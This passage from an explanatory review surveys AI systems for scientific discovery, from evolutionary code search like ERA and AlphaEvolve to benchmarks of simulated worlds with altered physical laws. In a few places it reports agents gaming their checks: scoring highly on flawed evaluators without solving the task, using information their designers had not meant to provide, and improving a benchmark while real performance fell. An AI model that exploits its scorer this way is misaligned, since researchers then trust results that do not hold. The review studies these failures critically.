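2. The search code picks a few earlier programs from a database, favouring high scores but keeping some variety.
3. It puts them into a prompt and asks a language model for a better version.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores its output.
5. The search code stores the program with its score and goes back to step 2.

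FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024, evolved short pieces of code in this way and found new constructions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. It kept several separate populations of programs, called islands, and periodically replaced the weakest islands with copies from the strongest, so that one early success didn't take over the search. It needed many attempts, and Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, cites one result that took two million programs and $800 to $1,400 of computing. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, works on whole codebases and adds a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into types and keeps the best of each. Its makers tried it on more than fifty mathematical problems, and Smith reports that it set new records on about one in five. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, aims to need far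 fewer attempts, partly by rejecting programs that resemble earlier ones.

The model has a smaller role here than in SciExplorer. It doesn't choose which earlier programs it sees, and it can't run its own tests before submitting a program. These systems are general in that the same search code works on any problem, given a new evaluator. But people write the evaluator, and in doing so they define the search space.

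### ERA in six fields

ERA, short for Empirical Research Assistance, applies this kind of search to the software scientists use every day. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a preprint, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. Nature published the work in May 2026. That month, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that selected testers could try a prototype Google had built with ERA's help.

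ERA arranges its programs in a tree, in which every new program is a branch of the one that the model rewrote. To pick the next program to rewrite, it uses a rule known from the game-playing program AlphaZero. In its usual form, the rule takes the program with the largest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $Q$ is the program's score, $P$ an advance estimate of its promise, $N$ the number of rewrites so far, $n$ the number that started from this program, and $c$ a constant. Suppose that $cP = 0.1$ and $N = 100$. A program with a score of 0.9 and 49 rewrites gets $0.9 + 0.1 \times 10/50 = 0.92$. A program with a score of 0.8 and only 4 rewrites gets $0.8 + 0.1 \times 10/5 = 1.0$, so the search tries the weaker program next. The rule keeps the search from spending its whole budget on an early leader.

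Aygün and colleagues developed ERA on 16 practice competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models. They then applied it to six scientific tasks.

| Field | Task | Specialist methods | ERA's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics | Merge gene-activity data from many laboratories without erasing real differences between cells | 15 leading methods on a public leaderboard | 40 of 87 programs beat every published method; the best one beat the top method by 14 percent |
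| Public health | Forecast US COVID-19 hospital admissions | Expert teams, and an official ensemble of their forecasts | Average error score of 26, against 29 for the ensemble |
| Satellite images | Assign each pixel to one of 17 kinds of land cover | Five published networks, the best scoring 0.762 | 0.80 to 0.82 |
| Neuroscience | Predict the activity of 71,721 neurons in a larval zebrafish | Time-series models and a video model | Lowest error, though one-step forecasts needed a second search |
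| Time series | Forecast 28 datasets from seven domains | A leaderboard as it stood in May 2025 | Better than the leaderboard with a separate program for each dataset |
| Numerical analysis | Evaluate integrals that a standard routine gets wrong | `quad()`, from the Python library SciPy | 17 of 19 unseen integrals correct to within 3 percent; `quad()` got none |

The genomics result is the most convincing because the search used one dataset and the final test used six others, with 1.7 million cells, so ERA couldn't tune its programs to the test. Without outside ideas, ERA wrote a program similar to ComBat, the best published method, and already improved on the leaderboard. Aygün and colleagues then gave it summaries of nine published methods, one at a time, and it improved eight of them. The overall winner started from BBKNN, which links each cell to its nearest neighbours in every batch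 of data. ERA's version first runs ComBat to remove the general shifts between batches, then looks for neighbours. When Aygün and colleagues added the ComBat step by hand to the original BBKNN, that improved too, so ERA's advantage over the specialist tools here came largely from combining two of them.

The other comparisons need more care. The COVID-19 teams had to submit their forecasts before anybody knew the outcome, whereas ERA forecast the same season afterwards, using the data preceding each week. In the numerical task, Aygün and colleagues had selected integrals on which `quad()` fails, so `quad()` was certain to score zero. ERA's program cuts an infinite integral into pieces and speeds up their sum by repeatedly averaging neighbouring partial sums. For example, the series $1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 + \dots$ adds up to 0.693. Its first four partial sums are 1, 0.5, 0.833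 and 0.583, and three rounds of averaging turn them into 0.698. This textbook technique is useful, but the program tries `quad()` first and switches only when `quad()` reports a large error or breaks down, so it still accepts wrong answers that `quad()` does not flag.

In every field, people chose the task, wrote the description, prepared the data and defined the score. They chose tasks on which progress had been slow and which mattered to at least one of the paper's researchers. In genomics and epidemiology, they also arranged a supply of research ideas. The choice of score affects what kind of science the search produces. For the zebrafish, Aygün and colleagues also asked for a model made of simulated neurons, which a biologist could interpret. It predicted less accurately than the video model, so a search scored only on prediction error would discard it.

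Nature's referees raised similar points about the first submission, in reports released as *Peer Review File* (2026). One noted that five of the six tasks were predictive modelling, and concluded that the evaluation showed "engineering and optimization performance rather than genuine scientific discovery". The same referee pointed out that users must still work out how to score their own problem, and that the May 2025 leaderboard left out several strong newer forecasting methods. Two referees objected that the submission gave no computing costs. Without those, nobody could tell whether ERA matched the specialists at equal cost.

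### Adjusting specialist tools instead of replacing them

A laboratory that already has a good specialist tool often only needs to make it work on its own images. Wang, Horstmann and colleagues (2025) gave this job to a simple agent in *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization*, which they presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. The agent gets a description of the images and a list of 98 image-processing functions. Without changing the tool itself, it writes code that prepares the images for the tool and cleans up the tool's output. It then sees the score on 25 to 100 labelled images and tries again.

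The agent's functions were compared with those the tools' own makers had written. According to the supplement to *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization*, the makers of two of the tools had worked on their functions for several months to more than three years. The agent needed one to two days of computing.

| Tool | Task | Makers' code | Agent's code | Agent's top candidates that beat the makers |
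|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | Find fluorescent spots | 0.841 | 0.867 | 10.5% |
| Cellpose | Outline cells | 0.402 | 0.409 | 80.5% |
| MedSAM | Outline marks on skin | 0.820 | 0.971 | 95.5% |

The last column matters because of how Wang and colleagues picked the winners. They took the 15 best candidates on the practice images, ran all 15 on the test images, and reported the highest test score. A real user couldn't do that without already having the answers. If each of 15 independent candidates has a 10.5 percent chance of beating the experts, at least one will do so about four times in five, so the Polaris win is weak evidence. The Cellpose gain is tiny but held up on four divisions of the data. The MedSAM gain is large and reliable, but MedSAM's makers wrote their code for many kinds of medical image, while the agent only had to handle one.

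Helping the agent had mixed effects. Showing it the experts' code raised its Polaris score to 0.929, because the experts knew a good value for one threshold that the model consistently got wrong. The same kind of help lowered its MedSAM score to 0.888, probably because it discouraged the agent from trying other approaches.

Agents have done worse when they had to build the whole solution. On *ReX-MLE* (2025), a benchmark of medical imaging challenges, three machine-learning engineering agents fell short of expert practice. They could find a widely used method in the literature but couldn't judge whether it suited the data. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the specialist tool already had most of that judgement built in.

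### Random sampling against ShinkaEvolve

ERA and AlphaEvolve may have done well for reasons other than their search methods. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with two simple baselines. *Random sampling* sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. *Sequential sampling*, which ignores the scores until the end, generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without crashing, asks for another batch, and repeats this a few times.

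One comparison tested two simple baselines, random sampling and sequential sampling, against ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the same minimal prompts and a budget of $20 per problem. Random sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied on two, while sequential sampling beat it on four and tied on two. The baselines also finished in one to three hours instead of about ten, because they can run many attempts at once. Sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

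ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, so any single win could be luck. Bad faith or bad tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Risi works at Sakana AI, Gideoni did part of the research there, and one of ShinkaEvolve's creators helped with the runs. The baselines weren't always close to the best result. When the task was to find as many spheres as possible that touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 and both baselines stopped at 438. Models tend to build an answer to this problem from scratch instead of extending a known one, and 20 dollars' worth of attempts didn't overcome that.

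If the search method matters so little, something else must explain the differences between published results. Gideoni and colleagues found two candidates, one of which is the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known total, advice to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and the name of a suitable optimisation routine. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in three runs out of three with this prompt, and in one out of three with a bare prompt. With only six runs, a split this favourable to the hints would come up one time in five even if they had no effect. Still, it is plausible that the hints help, so a comparison between two systems with different prompts may really be a comparison of their hints.

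The stronger evidence concerns how the problem is formulated. One of the nine problems is to find the lowest possible bound in an *uncertainty inequality*, which limits how narrowly a function and its frequency spectrum can both be concentrated. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, but no further. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and be easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The reformulation lowered the bound by a further 0.0039, about twenty times the improvement from the earlier search.

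This counts against elaborate pipelines, since their extra parts took more work and money and made no visible difference to the bound. AI systems in general also deserve less of the credit, because someone with mathematical training had to see that the original search space left out the better solutions. None of the systems found this, and none could have, because the evaluator accepted only answers in the original form.

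The same study includes Kaggle competitions, which help explain one of ERA's results. Aygün and colleagues report that tree search clearly beat the best of 1,000 independent samples on their practice competitions, which seems to contradict the mathematical results. Gideoni and colleagues similarly found that random sampling was competitive with AIDE, a search system built for Kaggle, in only 2 of 10 competitions, but sequential sampling beat AIDE in 6. Seeing earlier attempts therefore helps in this kind of work, though a clever rule for selecting them may not. ERA's published comparison has no simple sequential baseline, so it doesn't settle whether the tree was necessary.

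Any search does worse when its evaluator is noisy. Gideoni and colleagues also had systems design scaffolds for answering questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. By their figures, running each question three times leaves a random error of roughly 2 percentage points in a scaffold's score. The luckiest of 50 equally good scaffolds would then look about 5 points better than it is, and a search that keeps the highest scorer would choose it. On new questions, all the evolved scaffolds did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

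### Does the scientific method help an agent?

Smith reached a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. The Little Scientist was meant to show that an agent does better if it works like a scientist. The agent must write down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before it changes any code, then explain the difference between the prediction and the result. When it gets stuck, a second agent proposes a new way of looking at the problem.

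The task was to find *motifs*, the short DNA patterns to which proteins called transcription factors attach. The specialist tool is STREME, from a family of programs developed over three decades. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a real binding sequence ranks above a control sequence, so guessing gives 0.5. The agent's program, DALE, averaged 0.842 over 132 transcription factors against STREME's 0.803, and ran 11 times faster. The agent had received feedback on 15 of the 132 during development, but DALE's lead is the same without them. The work cost a few hundred dollars and used GLM-4.7, a fairly modest model.

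The agent needed human help to get there. Its first 13 days ended with 49 runs in a row that brought no improvement. Smith found that the artificial benchmark didn't reflect real performance and that a bug was deleting the detailed feedback before the agent could read it. After Smith switched to real data, restored the feedback and made other changes, the agent produced its winning program within ten days.

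Smith then ran an ablation study of the framework with ten versions of the agent, having registered most of the design and success criteria in advance. Each version was run ten times. For comparison, Smith also collected about 200 single attempts by fresh agents and calculated the expected best score from any 15 of them. The full scientific procedure averaged 0.794 after 15 rounds. The expected best score from 15 independent attempts was 0.846, using about a seventh of the computing. The highest-scoring version, at 0.890, was given only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and its own last attempt.

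Even that lead disappeared on real data. On 53 transcription factors not used in the search, the best program from the full procedure scored 0.877, the best single attempt 0.876 and the best from the minimal version 0.874. The minimal version had improved on the benchmark without getting better at finding motifs. In one run of another version, the score on real data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the benchmark score kept climbing, so only validation on separate data revealed the problem.

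Smith concludes that such agents don't reason beyond their training, and that automated research is sampling, selection and remixing. One task and one model can't support so broad a conclusion. SciExplorer is weak evidence against it, since its scores seemed to drop without the general scientific instructions. The two agents also differed in what they could learn as they worked. SciExplorer chose experiments, and a good experiment rules out whole classes of laws. The Little Scientist mostly learned whether a program had scored a little higher or lower, which is information that repeated sampling also uses well.

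### Letting the agent run the search

If a search strategy designed by people adds little, researchers can drop it or let the agent decide how to search. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide in *AgentDiscover*. They cite a comparison by Gupta and colleagues, in which none of 30 fixed search strategies reliably beat a simple baseline, and argue that no strategy suits every problem. In AgentDiscover, a coding agent looks up earlier attempts in a database, writes its own tools, runs its own experiments and chooses when to submit a program. When it stalls, it records what it has learned and stops, and a new agent takes over with the same database but without the previous agent's reasoning. AgentDiscover is much closer to a generalist agent than AlphaEvolve is.

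The clearest comparison is a programming puzzle from Anthropic, which asks for the fastest possible code on a simulated processor. Every system used the same model, Claude Opus 5, and the same evaluator. AgentDiscover got the code down to 1,016 processor cycles for $25 and 960 for $100. The best of four rivals reached 1,098. In each of five past programming contests, AgentDiscover's programs would have beaten every human competitor. On eleven mathematical and systems problems, where the systems shared a different model, it led on seven and tied on four, including circle packing. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small margins mean little, but the lead on the processor puzzle is large.

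These results are more consistent with those of the simple baselines than they appear. On circle packing, every decent method scores near 2.636 because there is hardly any room for improvement. The processor puzzle left plenty, and an agent that could test ideas before submitting them used its budget better than a fixed loop did. Farahbakhsh and colleagues didn't include plain sampling, the cheapest alternative, in their main comparisons, so the size of the agent's advantage over it is unknown.

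Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026), in *EurekAgent*, also leave the research strategy to the agent and focus on its environment. One session prepares the software, another proposes ideas, and up to three more work on those ideas in parallel. The agents can submit programs to the evaluator but can't read or alter the scoring code. EurekAgent runs on Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the openly available model GLM-5.1. It placed 26 circles for less than $11, with a total of 2.635999 against an earlier record of 2.635986.

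Some of these margins are small, and that record beat the earlier one by only 0.000013. The evaluator allows overlaps of up to a millionth, so enlarging all 26 circles by half a millionth would add the same amount to the total. The earlier record had the same allowance, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that EurekAgent found a better arrangement. In a set of seven Kaggle competitions, EurekAgent won medals in six and its closest rivals in five, though the systems used different models.

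One problem appears in all of these studies and allows a rough comparison. The *first autocorrelation inequality* concerns a non-negative function $f$ on the interval from $-\tfrac14$ to $\tfrac14$. The aim is to make the following ratio as small as possible:

$$\frac{\max_t \int f(x)\,f(t-x)\,dx}{\left(\int f(x)\,dx\right)^2}$$

A flat function with the value 1 gives $0.5/0.5^2 = 2$. Cleverer shapes do better:

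| System | Language model | Ratio | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | none | 1.50973 | |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini | 1.505 | unknown |
| Random sampling | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.535 | $20 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 | 1.522 | $20 |
| Sequential sampling | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.519 | $20 |
| EurekAgent | GLM-5.1 | 1.502861 | under $17 on average over three problems |
| AgentDiscover | Claude Opus 5 | 1.50274 | $100 |

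The two newer agents did far better than the simple baselines, and EurekAgent cost no more to run. But they also had newer models and could search the web, where a solution scoring 1.502863 was already public. The baselines used a model whose knowledge ended before AlphaEvolve appeared. Nobody has yet tried random sampling with a 2026 model and access to the same sources, so we can't tell from the table how much of the agents' lead comes from their design.

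General coding agents seem to have caught up with agents built for research. Xin and colleagues cite ResearchClawBench, a set of 40 research tasks in ten fields, on which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex outperformed every specialised research system tested.

A stronger search also finds the flaws in an evaluator sooner. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier work gave high scores to programs that didn't solve the task. On a signal-processing problem, AgentDiscover scored 0.926 under the original evaluator and 0.795 after they repaired it. People still have to write the scoring function, and this gets harder as the agents improve.

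### When a proof checker keeps the score

Mathematics has an evaluator with almost no such loopholes. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so there is no test set to overfit and no tolerance to exploit. But an almost finished proof gets no partial credit, so a search has to break the problem into smaller statements that Lean can check one at a time. Elaborate search may not be essential here either. Gideoni and colleagues point to a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open theorems, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

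The largest results came in the autumn of 2026, from general-purpose models. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the proof was in Lean a day after the models found it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

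Mathematicians had already done much of the work of a blueprint. They had posed both problems, and had shown that local smoothing was worth the effort by proving that it implies two other central conjectures of analysis. Volunteers had spent years building Lean's library of definitions and theorems, in which people and models can state such problems exactly. For the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician, Alpöge, also took part in the search. In an account that Zvi Mowshowitz published in November, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Unlike SciExplorer, then, the model had more than a problem description to work from, and this case doesn't show whether it would have found the approach without an expert's help.

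Unlike the other evaluators, the proof checker settles whether the result can be trusted, so nobody has to read the 17 million lines. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement at the top means what Riemann meant, because Lean can't check that.

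## Simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws: discovery or recall

The *recall objection* is that a generalist agent recognises laws rather than discovering them. A language model has been trained on much of published physics, so it needs only a few experiments to match an unknown oscillator to one in a textbook. That skill may be useless for a law that no textbook contains. SciExplorer's weaker results on unusual systems give the objection some support. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, report a strong version from debates at their employer, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). On this view, models learn a probability distribution from existing data, so they can at best derive simple consequences of rules they have already seen, no matter how many instruments they are given.

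One way to test whether an AI scientist is discovering a law or recalling it is to build a world in which the textbook answer is wrong. NewtonBench, a benchmark from 2025, alters known formulas such as the law of gravitation but keeps their general form. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piȩkos and colleagues, 2025) instead controls how much information the agent gets about each problem in advance. If the agent scores lower without that information, it was relying partly on prior knowledge. Both benchmarks still give the agent the relevant variables, although finding those is often the hard part of research.

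### Twenty-two worlds with altered forces

*DiscoverPhysics*, released in May 2026, leaves that part to the agent. It consists of 22 simulated worlds of moving particles. In one, attraction fades exponentially with distance; in another, the force keeps switching between attraction and repulsion; in a third, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones. Eleven of the worlds are public, and the other 11 are private so that later models can't learn all the answers in training.

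The agent is told only that the laws may differ from ours and how to request an experiment. In each round it releases test particles and chooses their starting positions and velocities, the measurement times and, in some worlds, the particles' charges or masses. An *N-body simulator*, a program that calculates how several bodies move under the forces between them, returns the trajectories with 5 percent noise. The agent can also propose a law and have a tool fit its constants. After at most 16 rounds it submits a short written explanation and a Python function that predicts the motion.

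Each submission gets two scores. The *trajectory error* measures predictive accuracy on particles the agent has never seen:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{mean squared distance between predicted and true positions}}{\text{variance of the true positions}}$$

This error is roughly $1 - R^2$, so 0 is perfect and 1 is about as bad as always guessing the average position. For the *explanation score*, another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the agent's explanation from 0 to 1 against a human-written rubric. In the world with the exponentially fading force, the agent gets full marks only if it identifies the fading, estimates its length scale as roughly between 1 and 4 (the true value is 2), and says what each particle's adjustable property does. An ordinary power law earns at most 0.6. An agent passes a world if its error is below 0.1 and its explanation scores at least 0.9.

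Eleven models made five attempts at each world:

| Model | Mean explanation score | Typical trajectory error | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
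| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 4.5% |

The other four models passed no worlds. GPT-5.4 passed one world in five attempts and its successor, GPT-5.5, passed eight, so results on this benchmark go out of date quickly.

Luck in the choice of experiments matters a good deal. In one run in the world with the alternating force, Opus 4.7 detected that the particles' velocities oscillated, measured over much longer times, and found the law in four rounds. In another run, which differed only in its random seed, it guessed a static force from the early motion. It then measured over shorter and shorter times, which were too short to show the alternation, and submitted the wrong law with confidence.

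The tests of SciExplorer did not show how much its choice of experiments contributed, because the key ablation also removed its tools. *DiscoverPhysics* isolates the effect of that choice by giving some agents randomly placed particles and leaving everything else unchanged. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose their own experiments. The openly available models did about equally well either way, which suggests they gained little from being able to experiment.

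Both leading models failed in worlds that contained something hidden. In the failed runs on the world with invisible particles, neither model proposed that unseen bodies were present. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. In two runs on a world with three hidden kinds of particle, the model worked out from the data that the particles pulled with different strengths, then discarded this as overfitting.

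### A good prediction with a wrong explanation

An invented example shows how the two scores can come apart. Suppose the true attraction at distance $r$ is $e^{-r/2}/r$, a single force that fades exponentially. An agent measures it only at distances between 1 and 3 and fits a flexible equation with three adjustable constants:

$$F(r) = \frac{0.939}{r} - 0.380 + 0.047\,r$$

At a distance of 1.5, the true force is 0.315 and the equation gives 0.317. The equation is accurate to about 1 percent between 1 and 3, so it would predict the motion of new particles in that range very well. However, it is most naturally read as describing an attraction, a constant repulsion and a weak spring, none of which exists in the simulated world. At a distance of 10, it gives a force about 270 times too strong.

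Equations of this general shape are sometimes right. In another *DiscoverPhysics* world, Opus 4.7 proposed an attraction of $8/r$ and an outward push of $0.05r$, and both were real. The formula alone doesn't show whether it is right, so an agent has to measure outside the range it has already fitted.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 differed in this respect, though less clearly than the benchmark's headline suggests. GPT-5.5's typical error was a fifth of Opus's, yet it passed fewer worlds. Their average explanation scores differ by 0.02, which is less than the uncertainty in either score, so the gap doesn't show that Opus explains better. The effect of extra rounds is better evidence of a difference. GPT-5.5 gave the better explanations with 2, 4 or 8 rounds, but they hardly improved after four, although its errors kept shrinking. Opus kept improving on both scores and overtook GPT-5.5 on explanation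 at 16 rounds. The benchmark's makers think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine its constants, while Opus more readily changes its picture of the world.

They also had Opus 4.7 classify the causes of failure in the public-world runs that missed the accuracy threshold, which were 20 of 55 for GPT-5.5 and 30 of 55 for Opus itself. Opus attributed nine of GPT-5.5's failures to never considering the right kind of law and eight to code that broke down when particles nearly collided. The most common cause of its own failures was experiments that couldn't separate rival hypotheses (eight), followed by not considering the right kind of law (six) and code that didn't match its own description of the physics (five). These counts are only rough because Opus was one of the two models being compared.

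Part of the measured gap between prediction and explanation comes from the rubrics. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, checked whether the permitted experiments could settle everything that the public worlds' rubrics reward. In two worlds they could not. The makers had generated the force there with an unusual mathematical operator, the fractional Laplacian, and the rubrics give top marks for naming it. But the resulting force is exactly an ordinary power law,

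$$F \propto \frac{1}{r^{\,3-2\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the operator's setting. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used in one of these worlds, this is the familiar inverse-square law, and no experiment can tell the two descriptions apart. A run of Qwen3.5 in that world submitted an inverse-square law and predicted the motion almost perfectly. The judge gave its explanation 0.5, partly for missing a "slower decay" that the simulated force doesn't have. Qwen3.5 was right about the force, and the rubric was wrong.

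Shetty and Braga-Neto then looked at every combination of model and world in which the predictions were accurate on average. All 15 combinations in the two faulty worlds scored below 0.9 on explanation, but so did 19 of the other 32, so the gap between prediction and explanation remains even without the faulty worlds. Some of these 19 concern distinctions that an agent could settle only with experiments other than the standard ones, which is fair to expect of a scientist. The invisible particles are detectable with the standard experiments, so the models' failure to find them was genuine. The gap is therefore real but smaller than the published scores imply. It matters in practice because, as researchers have warned, scientists may mistake accurate output for understanding.

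### Albert and Alloy

Rowstron and Chadha designed their own test of the recall objection for ARIA, with worlds modelled loosely on several sciences. Their agent, Albert, divides the work among five roles, all played by a language model:

- The *Explorer* takes the first measurements.
- The *Theorist* proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each.
- The *Director* picks the one to test next, or decides to submit a theory.
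- The *Technician* runs the chosen experiment without changing the plan.
- The *Chronicler* condenses the records when they become too long for the model.

This organisation is more elaborate than SciExplorer's, but it contains no knowledge of any science. Albert worked in five worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five rules that don't hold on Earth and three to six simulated instruments. A run could last 24 hours. Rowstron and Chadha have not published the rules, to keep them out of future training data.

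Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times per world and counted the rules it found in its best run. In the causal world, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 found all but one. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and those three worlds included rules that no model found. Scores rose sharply over the six months before the test, but a model's success in one world poorly predicted its success in another.

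The scoring is generous in two ways. Rowstron and Chadha picked the best run by checking it against the hidden rules, much as Wang and colleagues picked their winners by test score. They also didn't deduct points for false rules, so an agent that reports three true rules and two invented ones scores the same as one that reports only the three true ones. The results show what the models can find, but not how far a user could trust a theory from Albert.

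In early runs, some agents also used information that Rowstron and Chadha hadn't meant to provide. A score therefore counts as evidence of discovery only if each run is isolated from the others and a record shows which experiment produced each observation.

The companion benchmark, Alloy, tests optimisation by having the agent mix 40 unnamed ingredients to make the best possible material. The final score depends on the material's true quality, but the measurements are noisy, so a lucky reading can make a mixture look better than it is. The first 15 experiments carry no penalty, and each further one lowers the score. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, each made 50 attempts in each of four set-ups. In the simplest, Albert only used the instruments. In the others, it could also write code, keep notes on strategy from earlier runs, or do both.

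Simply providing these additions helped surprisingly little and could make results more variable. With code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. The Gemini models often wrote large optimisation programs that ran into the time limit. GPT-5.4 wrote small scripts centred on its best mixture so far, and with notes as well as code it needed only about 22 experiments. Rowstron and Chadha also built a specialist optimiser for the task as a reference, but draw no conclusion about whether it beat the agents.

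### LongChang: worlds without a question

All these tests at least give the agent the hint that there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that hint too in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* Their benchmark, LongChang, puts the agent in a simulated room with a few balls and boxes and gives it the instruction to "explore freely and report what you learn". Fourteen scenes each have one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly. A fifteenth, with ordinary physics, is the control. The agent can push, throw and hold objects, and design its own instruments, such as a pendulum to check whether gravity is tilted or a platform to weigh things.

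A run counts as a discovery only if its report states the law correctly, including the law's conditions, and the recorded experiments support all of the report's claims. Of the 12 models, only OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra made any discoveries, in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7 percent).

One of GPT-6-Astra's experiments, on a law that no textbook contains, is as good evidence against the recall objection as any in these studies. A red ball and a blue ball had swapped colours in one collision and swapped back in the next. This could mean that balls exchange colours on contact or that each ball flips between red and blue. To distinguish these, GPT-6-Astra made two red balls collide. Both would stay red if balls exchange colours, and both would turn blue if they flip. They stayed red, so balls exchange colours.

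A model can find the correct law and still score zero, because one unsupported claim fails a whole report. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 7 runs, almost as many as GPT-6-Astra's 8, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. The two models differed mostly in how well they supported their claims. The only judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, and no person checked its verdicts, so it may have been biased towards OpenAI's models.

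Many runs failed because the agent didn't follow up on something odd. In a scene where a steady northward force on the red ball pauses after any push, Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball start moving again by itself but continued its planned tests, while GPT-6-Astra dropped its plan and investigated. Raising the turn limit from 100 to 500 didn't help, because GPT-6-Astra stopped after about 40 turns either way. It made 7 discoveries in the standard setup, 12 when told that a law might be altered and given a clue about the scene, and 2 when it couldn't build instruments. Both effects are plausible, but a difference of five runs in 42 could be chance.

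Models also made the opposite error in the control scene, which used ordinary physics. Across all models, the judge rejected 36 percent of the reports on this scene for announcing altered laws that weren't there or explaining normal events without evidence. One model attributed a ball's longer roll to a low-friction tile, although the ball was already moving when the model pushed it.

### Whether added structure helps

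If agents fail because they ignore evidence and stop early, a better scaffold might solve the problem. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) use a language model to compare the successes with the failures after each batch of attempts. The model writes short lessons about method into a *skill bank*, which the agent receives at the start of later attempts.

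They tested this on two *DiscoverPhysics* worlds with Claude Sonnet 5. The explanation score rose from 0.52 to 0.85 in the world with the alternating force, and from 0.58 to 0.92 in a world with a ring of particles. These gains provide little evidence of discovery, because the practice and test runs had the same hidden law and differed only in their noise, so the skill bank could have supplied the answer. Replaying old attempts without extracting any lessons had already raised the alternating-force score to 0.82. The ring world is also one of the two with a faulty rubric. Experiments can't reveal which name the rubric rewards, so they can't fully explain the score of 0.92.

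The stronger evidence in Chandra and colleagues comes from mechanical puzzles that follow ordinary physics but change layout between practice and test. On a catapult puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 11 percent of cases by experimenting from scratch and in 83 percent with a skill bank. Lessons from easier puzzles alone raised its success to 44 percent. Experience of similar problems clearly helps here, though the tasks are of a known kind.

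*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiCompass, a scaffold that makes the agent keep a tree of its hypotheses, mark each experiment as supporting, contradicting or neutral for each one, and review the whole tree before submitting. It provides no lessons from earlier runs. On the 11 public *DiscoverPhysics* worlds, EpiCompass cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's trajectory error from 0.121 to 0.012. The explanation score didn't improve (0.51 with the scaffold, 0.54 without). The number of worlds passed in three attempts still rose from two to four, probably because more of the submitted laws cleared the accuracy threshold.

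A separate analysis on NewtonBench, with a smaller model, suggests this is because bookkeeping helps an agent drop contradicted hypotheses more than it helps the agent come up with new ones. With bookkeeping, failures to abandon a contradicted hypothesis fell from 15.7 to 9.5 percent of runs, while failures to look beyond a narrow set of hypotheses fell only from 16.9 to 14.8 percent.

### How much of the recall objection survives

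GPT-5.5 found all five rules of a chemistry that exists only in ARIA's simulator, and GPT-6-Astra worked out a law about colliding balls that holds nowhere on Earth. Neither result could have come from memory, so the strong version of the objection, that these models only recall known laws, is wrong.

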